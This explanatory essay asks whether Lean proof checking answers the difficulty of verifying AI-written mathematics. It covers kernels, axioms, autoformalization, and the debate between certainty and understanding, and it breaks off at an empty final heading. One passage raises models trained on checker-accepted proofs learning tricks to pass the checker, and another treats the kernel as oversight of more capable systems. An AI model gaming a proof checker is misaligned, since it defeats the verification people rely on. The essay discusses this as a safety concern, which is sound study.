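# Formal proof checking as an answer to the validator's dilemma in mathematics

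## What the validator's dilemma is and how a proof assistant works

The validator's dilemma is that people must check what AI systems produce, but the skill to check comes from doing the work that those systems have taken over. Machine output grows with computing power, while the number of expert hours in a year hardly grows, so unchecked results pile up. The experts gained their judgement over years of producing results of the same kind. If the next generation leaves that production to machines, fewer people will be able to judge the output when there is the most of it to check. Researchers could keep doing the work by hand to stay in practice, but they would give up much of the speed that machines offer and have fewer hours left for checking.

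Mathematics has a more plausible solution to the validator's dilemma than any other field. For decades, computer scientists have written proof assistants, programs that check theorems and proofs step by step once they are written in a formal language. A proof assistant can check a proof that no person has followed. If its check is as good as an expert's, expert hours no longer limit how many results mathematics can absorb. Whether it is as good depends on what an expert does with a proof and what exactly the program checks.

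### What it means to check a proof by reading it

A natural-language proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose. For example, let a and b be even numbers. Then a = 2x and b = 2y for some whole numbers x and y, so a + b = 2(x + y), which is even.

Someone who checks this proof recalls what "even" means, sees why x and y must exist, multiplies out the bracket, and notices that x + y is again a whole number, as the definition requires. None of these steps are written down. Re-deriving a proof means supplying the missing steps oneself until every sentence follows from what came before. This takes seconds with school arithmetic. In a research paper, the author leaves out whatever a specialist would consider routine, because a complete proof would be too long for anyone to take in, and a phrase like "it is easy to see" can replace steps that take an afternoon to work out.

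Journals give this job to referees. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024), the sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 editors of mathematics journals and eight people who work for publishers, and collected about a hundred technical reports. His interviewees said that refereeing a paper took them eight to ten hours on average, though one did not find 50 hours unusual and another remembered spending about six weeks on nothing else. These figures are recollections, and the sample leans towards higher-ranking journals, but they are consistent with the practice of most journals, which ask for only one report on correctness because a second would double a very large effort. Suitable referees can also be scarce. One interviewee thought that for some papers perhaps five people in the world could work through all the details.

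Few referees check a proof line by line. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees described looking first for the skeleton of the argument, skipping the steps that known techniques would plainly handle, and slowing down at the steps they would not have known how to take. Referees can find those steps quickly because they have worked on the topic themselves or know which strategies others have tried. Someone who has never tried to prove things in a field does not know where a proof in that field is likely to go wrong, so the second half of the dilemma arises in ordinary refereeing even when no AI is involved.

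Referees also save time by going a little easier on authors with a good record in the area. That shortcut is of little use with AI-written proofs, whose mistakes fall in unfamiliar places. First Proof is a project in which mathematicians give AI models research-level problems. Mohammed Abouzaid, a member of its team, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the first round had shown how hard the answers were to check, and that no human who understood the words would make some of the errors. The team planned to use grant money and donations from AI companies to hire mathematicians as anonymous reviewers for the second round.

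Paying reviewers helps more with twenty entries than with twenty thousand, and expert time was already short. Greiffenhagen describes in a companion article how, as submissions rose, top journals began asking senior mathematicians for a "quick opinion" on a paper's importance and sending only the favoured papers on for checking. This is a sensible way to ration referees, but it doesn't increase the number of people who can check papers.

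### A proof that a program can check

In 2014 the mathematician Terence Tao suggested to a panel of fellow prizewinners that computers might one day take over this part of refereeing. Authors would write in a language that software could translate into a formal one, and would sometimes get an error message because "the computer does not understand how you derived this step". The prediction met with incredulity, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026). Tao's description fits proof assistants fairly well, except that the automatic translation came later.

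There are many proof assistants, including Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq (until recently called Coq). Mathematicians mostly use Lean, as do the AI systems that write proofs. Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft Research, and the Lean FRO (Focused Research Organization), a non-profit he co-founded, has led its development since July 2023. Lean is not an AI system. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, a mathematician explains that a language model predicts the next piece of text, while a proof assistant checks whether an argument proves the stated claim.

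Every expression in Lean has a type, which specifies what kind of thing it is. The number 7, for example, has the type `Nat`, for natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). A mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the type its author gave it. This can be laborious, but it is mechanical and requires no insight into the mathematics.

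Here is the theorem about even numbers in Lean, adapted from an example in Lean's official textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*. Lines starting with two dashes are comments, which Lean ignores.

```lean
-- the definition
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

-- the formal statement
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) :=
-- the proof
  match ha, hb with
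  | ⟨x, hx⟩, ⟨y, hy⟩ => ⟨x + y, by rw [hx, hy, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The definition is that a natural number n is even if there is (∃) some k with n = 2 × k. `Prop` marks the result as a proposition, something one can prove or refute. The statement that follows takes two natural numbers, a and b, and the assumptions that each is even, labeled `ha` and `hb`. The conclusion, that a + b is even, comes after the last colon.

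The rest is the proof. The word `match` splits the two assumptions into their parts. The assumption that a is even provides a number x and a fact `hx`, namely that a = 2 × x, and the assumption about b likewise provides y and `hy`. Showing that a + b is even requires a number whose double is a + b, and the proof uses x + y. It must then show that a + b = 2 × (x + y). The instruction `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces a and b by 2 × x and 2 × y and then multiplies out the bracket with a law from Lean's library, `Nat.mul_add`. The two sides are now identical and the proof is complete. If the author had used x + y + 1 by mistake, the two sides would not have matched after the rewriting, and Lean would have reported an error.

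A formal proof includes every step that a prose proof leaves the reader to fill in. This makes formal proofs long, and it also allows a program to check them.

### Which lines a person must read

If Lean reports no error, a person who wants to know what has been established must read the definition and the statement, but can skip the proof. They could skip it even if it were ten thousand lines long, with hundreds of intermediate results, because nothing that occurs only inside the proof affects what the final statement means.

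Lean does not check whether the definition says what its author intended. If a typo changed the 2 in it to a 3, Lean would still accept the whole file, because the sum of two multiples of three is a multiple of three and the same rewriting proves it. The theorem would still be called `even_add_even`, but it would be about multiples of three. In the reference manual, Lean's developers distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and make clear that Lean checks only the first.

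In the toy example this reading takes a minute. A research theorem may mention objects whose definitions rest on many layers of further definitions, and the formal statement includes all of them. The amount of reading therefore depends on how many definitions the statement uses, not on the length of the proof, which can be enormous even when the statement is short and in familiar terms.

### The kernel

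Lean is a large piece of software, with an editor, search tools and commands like `rw` that find steps for the user. Any of these could contain mistakes, but such mistakes matter little because Lean must turn every proof into a proof term, a complete object in a small core language, and pass it to the kernel. The kernel is the part of a proof assistant that decides whether a proof is valid. It works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the formal statement. This may require calculation. For example, to accept a proof that 2 + 3 = 5, the kernel can reduce both sides to the same number.

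The online guide *What is the kernel?* connects this design to the "de Bruijn criterion", which the computer scientist Adam Chlipala describes in a textbook. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it produces proof terms in a small language, however complicated the procedures that searched for them. Users can then ignore bugs in the search and rely on the checker alone. This is decisive for AI because a proof term that passes the checker is no less reliable if the language model that produced it guessed, made false starts or misunderstood its own argument.

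A small kernel also makes it practical for other people to write their own. Lean can export a proof in a format that a separately written program, called an external checker, can read and check again. Writing such a program is "not an afternoon project", according to *What is the kernel?*, but a determined amateur could do it. Lean's developers say that a small kernel that others can reimplement has been part of the project's goal from the beginning. Kernels are also programs and can have bugs.

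### Axioms and `sorry`

Every proof has to start from something. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and a result can be no more reliable than the axioms under it. Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the reference manual, lists three that belong to ordinary mathematical practice:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- `Classical.choice`: from any type that has at least one element, one may pick an element.
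- `Quot.sound`: when one sorts objects into groups by a relation, as one treats 1/2 and 2/4 as the same fraction, related objects become equal.

Anyone can add more axioms, and Lean cannot check whether they are consistent with the rest. In the manual's example, the added axiom is false, and Lean accepts a proof from it that 2 = 5.

Lean has a special axiom for unfinished work. If an author writes `sorry` in place of a proof, Lean accepts the statement as proved but issues a warning. A team can state the intermediate results that a large theorem needs, put `sorry` under each, and confirm that the theorem would follow from them before dividing up the missing proofs. But because `sorry` can "prove" anything, any result that depends on it remains unproved.

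A person can check for these things without searching thousands of lines. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom on which the theorem depends, directly or through other theorems, and shows `sorry` as `sorryAx`. The list is usually a few words long, and a person has to read it as well as the definitions and the statement. This check is not enough for unreviewed proofs written by AI systems. Lean's developers class them with proofs that may be intended to mislead, and recommend a stricter procedure with a separate tool.

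Mathematicians who learned mathematics on the basis of set theory may wonder whether Lean's types amount to the same mathematics. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) refers them to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. Werner showed that one can translate standard set theory into a type theory of the kind Lean uses, and translate a version of that type theory back into set theory, if one adds some axioms about very large infinite sets. A proof in Lean is therefore still a proof in ordinary mathematics.

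### Mathlib and autoformalization

Hardly anyone starts from nothing, as the toy example did. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, which volunteers began in 2017 and whose contents other people review before they go in. Hales puts it at nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code in October 2026, from more than 700 contributors. A year earlier it had just passed 2 million lines, by the count of van Doorn (2025), in *2 million*, a post to the Lean community's forum. (Another mathematician replied that over 300,000 of those lines were said to be blank.)

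The library saves work on the proof because anyone who needs a standard inequality can cite it. It also saves reading, since a statement in Mathlib's terms uses definitions that many people have already examined and built on. For example, a tutorial from ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin, shows that in Mathlib n is even if n = r + r for some r, while the textbook definition uses n = 2 × k. The two are equivalent, but a person has to notice that or prove it. With Mathlib loaded, Lean's search command also finds a one-line proof of the theorem about sums.

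Until recently, people had to do all formalization by hand, turning statements and proofs into a form that a proof assistant can check. Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal balls in space, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, according to Hales, who had proved the conjecture and led the effort. In autoformalization, an AI system reads a paper and writes the formal proof. In September 2025 the company Math, Inc. produced a formal proof of the prime number theorem this way, with people guiding the AI whenever it got stuck. Some months later its team tested its system, Gauss, on a proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions, and one of them told Scientific American that they were totally surprised when it produced the entire formal proof. The 24-dimensional case followed in March 2026. On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced a formalization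 of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Hales reports took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines. Line counts for AI-written proofs are somewhat inflated, since pruning cut the 24-dimensional proof from about 500,000 lines to 200,000, but the change from work-years to days is far too large to be explained by padding.

The Fermat formalization alone is about five times the size of Mathlib. A person reading one line a second, eight hours a day, would need about 450 days to finish it and would understand little at that pace.

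### Three views and six questions

Whether this resolves the dilemma is disputed. One view is that a machine-checked proof deserves trust even if nobody has read it. Tao comes close to this view in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, saying that forcing AI systems to write in a formally verified language "in principle, solves most of the problem", though he meant the narrower problem of convincing proofs that turn out to be wrong. Other mathematicians answer that the point of a proof is understanding, and that a proof nobody understands does not resolve the real difficulty. Others think that formal checking shifts the human task from checking proofs to checking the definitions and statements, which people still have to read.

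Much of the disagreement is about six questions. How many errors does refereed mathematics contain? Machine checking has to do better than that. Can one trust the proof checker itself? Does a formal statement mean what its author intended? Can people learn from machine-written proofs, and will they keep the skills that formal checking still needs? And can the empirical sciences, which have no kernel, have anything similar?

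## The view that a machine-checked proof can be trusted unread

Mathematicians who would trust a proof that nobody has read want proofs mainly for their reliability. Hales cares most about the consistency of mathematics and "its unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". An engineer who uses a theorem needs it to be true, but does not need to know why it is true. If reliability is the aim, reading a proof is just one way to check that it is correct, and a better way can replace it.

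On this view, finding a proof is hard, but once it has been written out in full, checking it is mechanical. The checking is done by a small program that is independent of the author, who may be a person or an AI system. The program rejects a wrong proof even if its author is dishonest or persuasive. It also accepts correct proofs that no living reader could follow. The validator's dilemma comes from relying on people whose skill depends on practice. Checking the proof itself doesn't require those people, so the dilemma does not arise for that task.

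### Finding a proof and checking one

Arithmetic has the same gap between finding and checking. To find out whether 8,051 is prime, one can divide it by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on). The first 22 fail, and the 23rd, 83, divides it exactly. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes a single multiplication. If a twenty-digit number is the product of two ten-digit primes, the same search takes more than 50 million divisions, while the multiplication still takes a few minutes by hand.

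The factors are a certificate, which is information that lets someone confirm an answer with far less work than it took to find. In *Automation and Validation*, John D. Cook mentions other certificates for optimization problems, equations and showing that a number is prime. With a certificate, the source of the answer doesn't matter. The factors of 8,051 could come from a textbook, a lucky guess or an unreliable person, and multiplying them would check the answer just as well.

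A formal proof is a certificate for a theorem. A fairly simple program can check it, because the program only has to confirm that each step follows one of a fixed list of rules. By contrast, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof.

A proof in prose is a much weaker certificate. Readers must supply the missing steps, which takes the skill that the dilemma puts at risk, and a fluent argument can fool them. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, Melanie Matchett Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI systems to convince people that they have a proof than to produce a correct one. On the radio programme Science Friday, in *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026), Daniel Litt said he had counted about 12 papers posted to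 the preprint server arXiv in September 2025 that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, a problem with a million-dollar prize. As far as he could tell, 11 of them were AI-generated nonsense.

Unlike a factorization, which anyone can check by multiplying the factors unaided, a formal proof can be too long for a person to check. Nobody can work through the 13 million lines of the Fermat formalization, so a computer has to check them, and people have to trust the program it runs.

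### Why the author's honesty does not matter

The argument for trusting a machine-checked proof unread relies on the de Bruijn criterion, which requires a proof assistant to produce proofs that a small, separate program can check, so only that program has to be correct. The criterion is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who began work on Automath, an early proof assistant, in the 1960s.

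Leonardo de Moura's slides for a talk in Minnesota, *Lean* (2026), demonstrate this with a deliberate mistake. He defines a number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k, and proves that 3 is odd by supplying k = 1. He then supplies k = 2, which would give 5, and Lean rejects the proof at once. He tells the audience that they don't need to trust him or his automation, and that "You only need to trust the small kernel."

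Ordinary mathematics depends much more on trusting the author. Emily Riehl, who appeared on Science Friday with Litt, said mathematicians have a strong norm against posting a proof they don't believe. Language models are not bound by this norm, so she would demand more of a proof from an AI system than of one from a person. If the proof is beyond human understanding and written only in natural language, she said, there is an argument for throwing it "in the garbage" and asking for a formalized one.

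Kevin Buzzard, in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), describes doing much the same. In July 2026 a correspondent sent him a 12-page paper giving an OpenAI model's counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. In an ordinary group with n elements, multiplying n copies of any element gives the identity, and the question was whether the same rule holds for more general objects called group schemes. Buzzard had once spent a week on the problem, but he replied that he did not read informal AI-generated mathematics and asked for a Lean version.

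Four hours later he had a 1,076-line proof from Anthropic's model Fable. He skimmed it for commands that might damage his computer, confirmed that the statement was the right one and used only concepts from Mathlib, and let Lean check the proof. He estimates that these steps took under five minutes in total. Mathematicians told Greiffenhagen that they spend eight to ten hours refereeing a paper.

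Other users of proof assistants have also taken this view. Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) observed in February that people with enough confidence in proof-checking software were happily letting language models write proofs. His example was a set of textbook proofs that a model had translated for HOL Light, whose checker has survived unusually intense audits.

An AI system might still produce a wrong proof that the checker accepts, since kernels have had bugs. Cook replies that the mistake in the proof would have to coincide with a bug that nobody has found, and thinks it far more likely that someone has proved the wrong thing. This is a good answer for accidental mistakes, but a weaker one for models trained with a reward for every proof the checker accepts, because such a model can learn any trick that gets a proof through. De Moura quotes Terence Tao on this danger and calls the kernel's soundness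 "AI safety infrastructure". The best protection is that Lean has several kernels, written independently by different people, and a false proof would have to get past all of them.

Benjamin Friedman raises a more philosophical objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but considers this "basically an appeal to authority" because he does not know that a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. By that standard, mathematicians do not know most of the results they use. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in which mathematicians rely on people they know and journals they trust, because no researcher can verify every result that new work needs. Lean is also an authority, but anyone can rerun its check, and the result does not depend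 on how well known the author is.

### The argument from scale

The case for trusting unread proofs gets stronger as their number grows. In March 2026 Riehl told Science Friday that many mathematicians expect a flood of long, complicated AI-written preprints with supposed proofs of famous theorems, and fear that people will never be able to tell whether the proofs are correct. If AI systems wrote their proofs for a proof assistant instead, she said, a computer could do at least part of the refereeing.

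On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical articles, by Friedman's count, and reported that its models had worked for an average of three hours on each result. At eight to ten hours per article, reading all 722 once would take 5,800 to 7,200 hours, or three to four years of full-time work for one person. No single person could do it because the articles range over many fields, so the few specialists in each field would have to read them.

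Papers like these may also take longer to referee than ordinary ones. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz, one of the best-qualified readers in the world, had worked towards a proof for years. On the first evening she could not yet judge the released proof, and found that it read like something by a person on psychedelics. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), wrote that apparently no human had understood the proof yet, but that "we're pretty sure that it's a proof" because it already had a Lean certificate.

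Only some of the OpenAI results came with such a certificate. Timothy Gowers would probably share Aaronson's confidence in those that did. In a passage quoted in the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, he imagines AI systems whose solutions come with automatic formalizations, "so there is no serious doubt about their correctness". The largest proofs are hardly practical to read. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the November proof of the hypothesis has 17.4 million lines of Lean.

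### How experts checked the unit distance result

Mathematicians could still check an AI's proof by reading it in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. With neighbouring points spaced 1 apart, nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. For large n, Erdős showed that a suitably scaled grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. This exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that the same is true for the best arrangement for each n. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI (2026) credits Will Sawin with showing that δ can be 0.014.

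OpenAI announced the result on May 20, about two weeks after the model produced it, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. In Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), Bill Gasarch names the company's own checkers as Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney. They asked Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory it used. In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, the main first-hand account, Litt writes that it "did not take long" to convince himself. The paper has nine authors and does not state how many hours they spent.

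Korbonits (2026) gives a more dramatic account in *Who Verifies the Verifier*, in which nine experts read a hundred-page argument over a weekend. But the companion paper mentions only one weekend, which Litt spent on possible improvements after he had accepted the proof. Nor did all nine check everything. Gowers writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory for a detailed assessment. The simplified proof takes only a few pages, and Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks this is why the check went smoothly. He writes that people might have been less willing to put time into the details if it had been a bit longer.

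Korbonits is right about the larger problem. Plausible proofs are multiplying, but experts have a fixed amount of time to check them. The unit distance proof was short, the problem was famous, and OpenAI could recruit some of the best mathematicians in the world to examine the proof. Few of the 722 articles in October had all three advantages.

Buzzard recounts that within a week of the announcement, the company Logical Intelligence had formalized the argument except for one deep theorem of number theory, whose proof takes more than 100 pages. Human readers could take that theorem from the literature. On June 26, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete version that assumed only the axioms of mathematics. OpenAI's model Sol had written its 1.2 million lines in three weeks. The human readers had finished more than a month earlier, but they had relied on a large body of older work that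 the formal version proved from the axioms.

Anyone confirming a formal result of this kind has little to read. For a related theorem about unit distances, Reservoir's *erdos-unit-distance-comparator* provides a short file with the definition and the statement, and a tool confirms that a separate library proves exactly that statement from Lean's three standard axioms. A reader satisfied with the short file can accept the theorem without having "to read or trust any of the proof code".

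### Supervising systems more capable than the supervisor

Brando Miranda argues in *Asking the Right Question* (2026) that the unit distance result showed that "informal expert review will not scale by itself". He treats proof checking as a model for scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot evaluate directly. He proposes that people check the question and leave the answer to the verifier. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A person can read that line and compare it with the formal statement, while the kernel checks the millions of lines that prove it.

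This kind of supervision works even when the supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises. The kernel has no mathematical insight, yet it can reject a wrong proof from a system that outperforms every mathematician. The kernel can stay the same as models improve, while a human reviewer or a second AI model that grades the first has to keep up.

De Moura applies the same method to software. He wrote a simple, inefficient three-line program, then asked an AI system for a more efficient version and a proof that the two always give the same result. The system wrote 70 lines of code and proof without supervision. De Moura did not have to understand them, because his own three lines defined what the answer should be.

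Miranda would take this much further, since he thinks most of what people care about could be expressed mathematically, "Love included." Cook has seen how hard this is even with aircraft. When he looked into collision-avoidance software for Amazon's drone programme, he found that the guarantee for the formally verified software covered only objects moving at exactly constant velocity and at the same altitude. Real aircraft do not fly like that, so the proof was of little use even though it was valid.

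### What the view does not claim

Even the firmest supporters of this view do not claim that a machine check shows a theorem to be important, new or illuminating. The kernel accepts a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even just as it accepts a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It also does not check who had an idea first. Wood complains, in the paper by Alon and colleagues, that the AI-written unit distance proof did not properly cite closely related ideas in earlier work, but a formal version would pass with or without those citations.

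Whether mathematicians learn anything from a proof is also a separate question. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, gives "a moderated yes" when he asks whether they understand discrete geometry better after the disproof. The disproof showed that number theory has more to contribute to such problems than anyone had suspected, but it brought no powerful new geometric tools. Although Riehl insists on formal proofs, she told Science Friday that an oracle that identified true theorems would not satisfy mathematicians. If a proof doesn't explain its conclusion, they look for one that does, and people who reprove old theorems win almost as much acclaim as those who prove new ones.

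## The view that a proof nobody understands does not solve the problem

Many mathematicians accept that Lean can certify a proof nobody has read, but deny that this resolves the validator's dilemma. They see human understanding as the main product of mathematics, and value theorems and proofs mostly for helping to produce it. An expert who reads a proof also learns its methods, finds other uses for them and gets ideas for new questions. If machines both write and check the proofs, nobody has to read them, and the number of certified theorems could grow for years without people understanding any more mathematics.

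### Thurston's argument

The usual source for this view is William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics rather than how they prove theorems, because to ask the latter is to assume that progress consists of proving theorems.

One of Thurston's examples was the four-colour theorem, that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a computer calculation far too long to follow by hand. Thurston thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the proof. In his view, people wanted to understand why the theorem was true as well as to know that it was. He wrote that beginners with a computer make a similar discovery when they print the first 10,000 primes and find they didn't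 really want the list.

His discussion of the derivative, the rate at which a quantity changes, shows what he meant by understanding. People can think of a derivative as speed at an instant, as the slope of a tangent, or as what a curve looks like under a stronger and stronger microscope. Thurston lists seven such ideas and remembers working to absorb each one and reconcile it with the others. He warns that the differences between them start to disappear once people translate them into formal definitions. The formal version is that f′(x) = d if for every ε > 0 there is some δ > 0 such that, whenever 0 < |h| < δ,

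|(f(x + h) − f(x))/h − d| < ε.

A proof assistant can work with the formal definition of a derivative alone. A person who knew only that definition could follow a proof line by line, but probably wouldn't think to use a derivative to find the highest point of a curve.

Thurston's main evidence comes from his own career. As a young man he worked on foliations, which divide a space into thin layers, like the pages of a book. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems and published the most important ones. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it. He thought the field still had interesting questions, but his papers were hard to learn from without his background, and he had left other people little to gain credit for.

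When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he took more care to help others understand his work. He sent lecture notes to about 1,200 people, concentrated on explaining his ways of thinking, and was slow to publish theorems he already knew how to prove. Other mathematicians found their own proofs and developed new concepts. He reported in 1994 that the field was thriving.

This is one man's account of his own influence. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget that he was also defending his work against criticism. The critics, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about generalizing from his own experience. But if Thurston was right about what happened in foliations, a run of correct, published theorems drove people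 away from the subject, which counts against the view that correct proofs are enough. An AI system that settled a field's main problems in a week might do the same on a larger scale.

He called formalization a very worthwhile project and expected programs that help with it to become part of mathematicians' standard equipment. But he considered formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being. Autoformalization has put them within reach. Whether they are still irrelevant depends on how much of a proof's value lies in the ideas people get from it.

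### Logical and intelligible proofs

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede distinguish logical proofs from intelligible ones. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a mechanical procedure can check without any grasp of the argument. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can explain to one another, connect with what they already know and reuse. For example, the sum of two even numbers is even because two groups of people that can each split into pairs can still do so after they merge. This proof is intelligible, and it also suggests what happens when people split into threes. A proof term in Lean's core language establishes the same theorem, but few people would get the idea from reading it.

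Historically, certainty and understanding usually came together. Nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first having some idea of why the theorem was true, and mathematicians used logical standards mainly to test ideas they already had. An AI system can produce a long chain of valid steps without giving anyone an idea they can use. De Toffoli and Duede wrote four days after OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which came with a Lean proof and a prose manuscript. They accept that the Lean proof secures certainty, but they call the result an answer and doubt that it is yet a solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problem, says it wants a proof "because a proof gives not only certitude, but also understanding".

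Experience with AI-written proofs supports the distinction. After the first round of First Proof, in February 2026, Daniel Litt estimated that AI systems had together solved six to eight of the ten problems. In a passage quoted in David Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy*, Litt writes that readers can usually identify the main ideas and obstacles in a human solution, while in the AI solutions "they are often completely unclear". The human authors had often invented useful objects and terms as they worked, whereas the models "usually just plow ahead". Seven months later, Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, still found models much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions, though he allows that a messy solution may contain new and important ideas. Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, more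 harshly call the results "dead logical artifacts".

Intelligible proofs with gaps also do harm. De Toffoli and Duede take their example from Jaffe and Quinn's *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), the article that provoked Thurston's essay. Jaffe and Quinn thought that proofs make mathematical claims reliable and that searching for them often yields new insights as a by-product. They worried about mathematicians who had the insight but left out the proof. One of their cases was Thurston's theorem about the geometry of Haken manifolds, a large class of three-dimensional spaces. They called it a grand insight with "beautiful but insufficient hints" of a proof, and wrote that for many investigators it became "a roadblock rather than an inspiration".

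Jaffe and Quinn gave two reasons why this happens. Other people cannot tell which parts of the work are safe to build on, and they gain little by completing the proof, because mathematicians rarely give credit twice for the same result. Jaffe and Quinn saw the same pattern in Henri Poincaré's 1895 paper on topology, which claimed more than it proved. The field took another fifteen or twenty years to get going.

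Thurston remembered the reception of his theorem differently. He wrote that mathematicians had accepted it very quickly and begun to use it, and that most people now felt secure in quoting it. He still agreed with Jaffe and Quinn on how a field can stall. One person takes the credit for a result, and others get almost none for the hard work they must do before they can use it. That work was proof in Jaffe and Quinn's cases and explanation in foliations.

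Supporters of machine checking can reply that certainty and understanding are separate goods, and that a formal proof supplies the certainty Jaffe and Quinn found missing. People who study a certified result need not worry that it is false. Readers of Thurston's notes told him that their seminars had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section. A formal proof would at least have assured them that the details could be worked out.

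This is right but incomplete, and people sometimes find the explanation afterwards. *Illustration beyond Proof* (Stange and Harriss, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, prompted by Ioannis Tsiokos, found a single solid shape that fills space but never in a repeating pattern. Tsiokos shared a 61-page paper and said he understood the geometric argument but not the mathematics. Chaim Goodman-Strauss then reduced the argument to eight pages built around one diagram. But certification only makes such study safe. Somebody must still want to do it, and this shape was new, striking and easy to draw. A technical theorem whose credit has already gone to a company's model is much less inviting.

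### Theorems as currency

Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, thinks AI has damaged the system mathematicians use to reward one another. The most valuable things they produce are new concepts and better ways of thinking, but these are much harder to judge than proofs. Since people could rarely prove a hard theorem without a new idea, a solved conjecture was good evidence of one, and universities could safely give their best jobs to those who proved the hardest theorems. Bessis compares a solved conjecture to a cryptographic proof of conceptual innovation. If a machine can solve conjectures without developing new concepts, a solved conjecture is no longer evidence of a new idea, even though the theorem is true.

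His own career shows that, even before AI, mathematicians' rewards only loosely matched the value of their work. He considers his best-known result to be lesser work than two definitions in a preprint he never submitted to a journal. The definitions made one of his favourite theorems easy to prove, and the language he built around them appears in a 700-page book. But he made his name with another paper, which used one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture.

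A machine may also solve a problem by connecting results already in the literature. Bessis calls the stock of unmade connections the Overhang and expects it to be gigantic, because a typical mathematician has read a few hundred papers out of millions. Shortly after inventing one of his two concepts, he found that it was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant branch of mathematics. He thinks a good language model might have noticed the resemblance early and proved the theorem before he did. Such discoveries would be real, but they would not show that the model could build a new theory.

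According to Stange and Harriss's summary of a September 2026 essay by Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, deep theorems were a reliable sign of deep thought because they were scarce and difficult, so they became the basis for awarding positions and prizes. Kra argues that AI has ended this scarcity and that mathematicians wanted understanding all along. For her, a proof is "a story, a picture, an insight, an explanation".

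Terence Tao has made the same point. In an interview that Bessis quotes, he calls the problem "kind of a proxy for measuring progress" and says that the process often matters more. He and 24 other Fields medallists went further in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They write that when a person solved a famous problem, it was a certain sign of new insights and methods, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until, ideally, students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies now rush to announce solutions, often before anyone has isolated the new ideas. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false statements "could destroy fertile ground". The declaration is about correct proofs from which nobody learns anything, so it is compatible with Tao's support for formal verification.

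Outsiders may suspect that mathematicians began to stress understanding only when machines overtook them at proving theorems. Bessis admits that the argument sounds like "an all-too-convenient excuse". In April 2026 he imagined an AI laboratory producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, and mathematicians looking like sore losers when they objected that nobody could understand it. He did not expect exactly this to happen, but seven months later there was a proof more than eight times as long. Thurston's essay is the best answer to the suspicion, because he argued for the importance of understanding when machines were no threat. But the profession went on rewarding theorems for another three decades, so outsiders had good reason to believe that theorems were the point.

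### When the truth is enough

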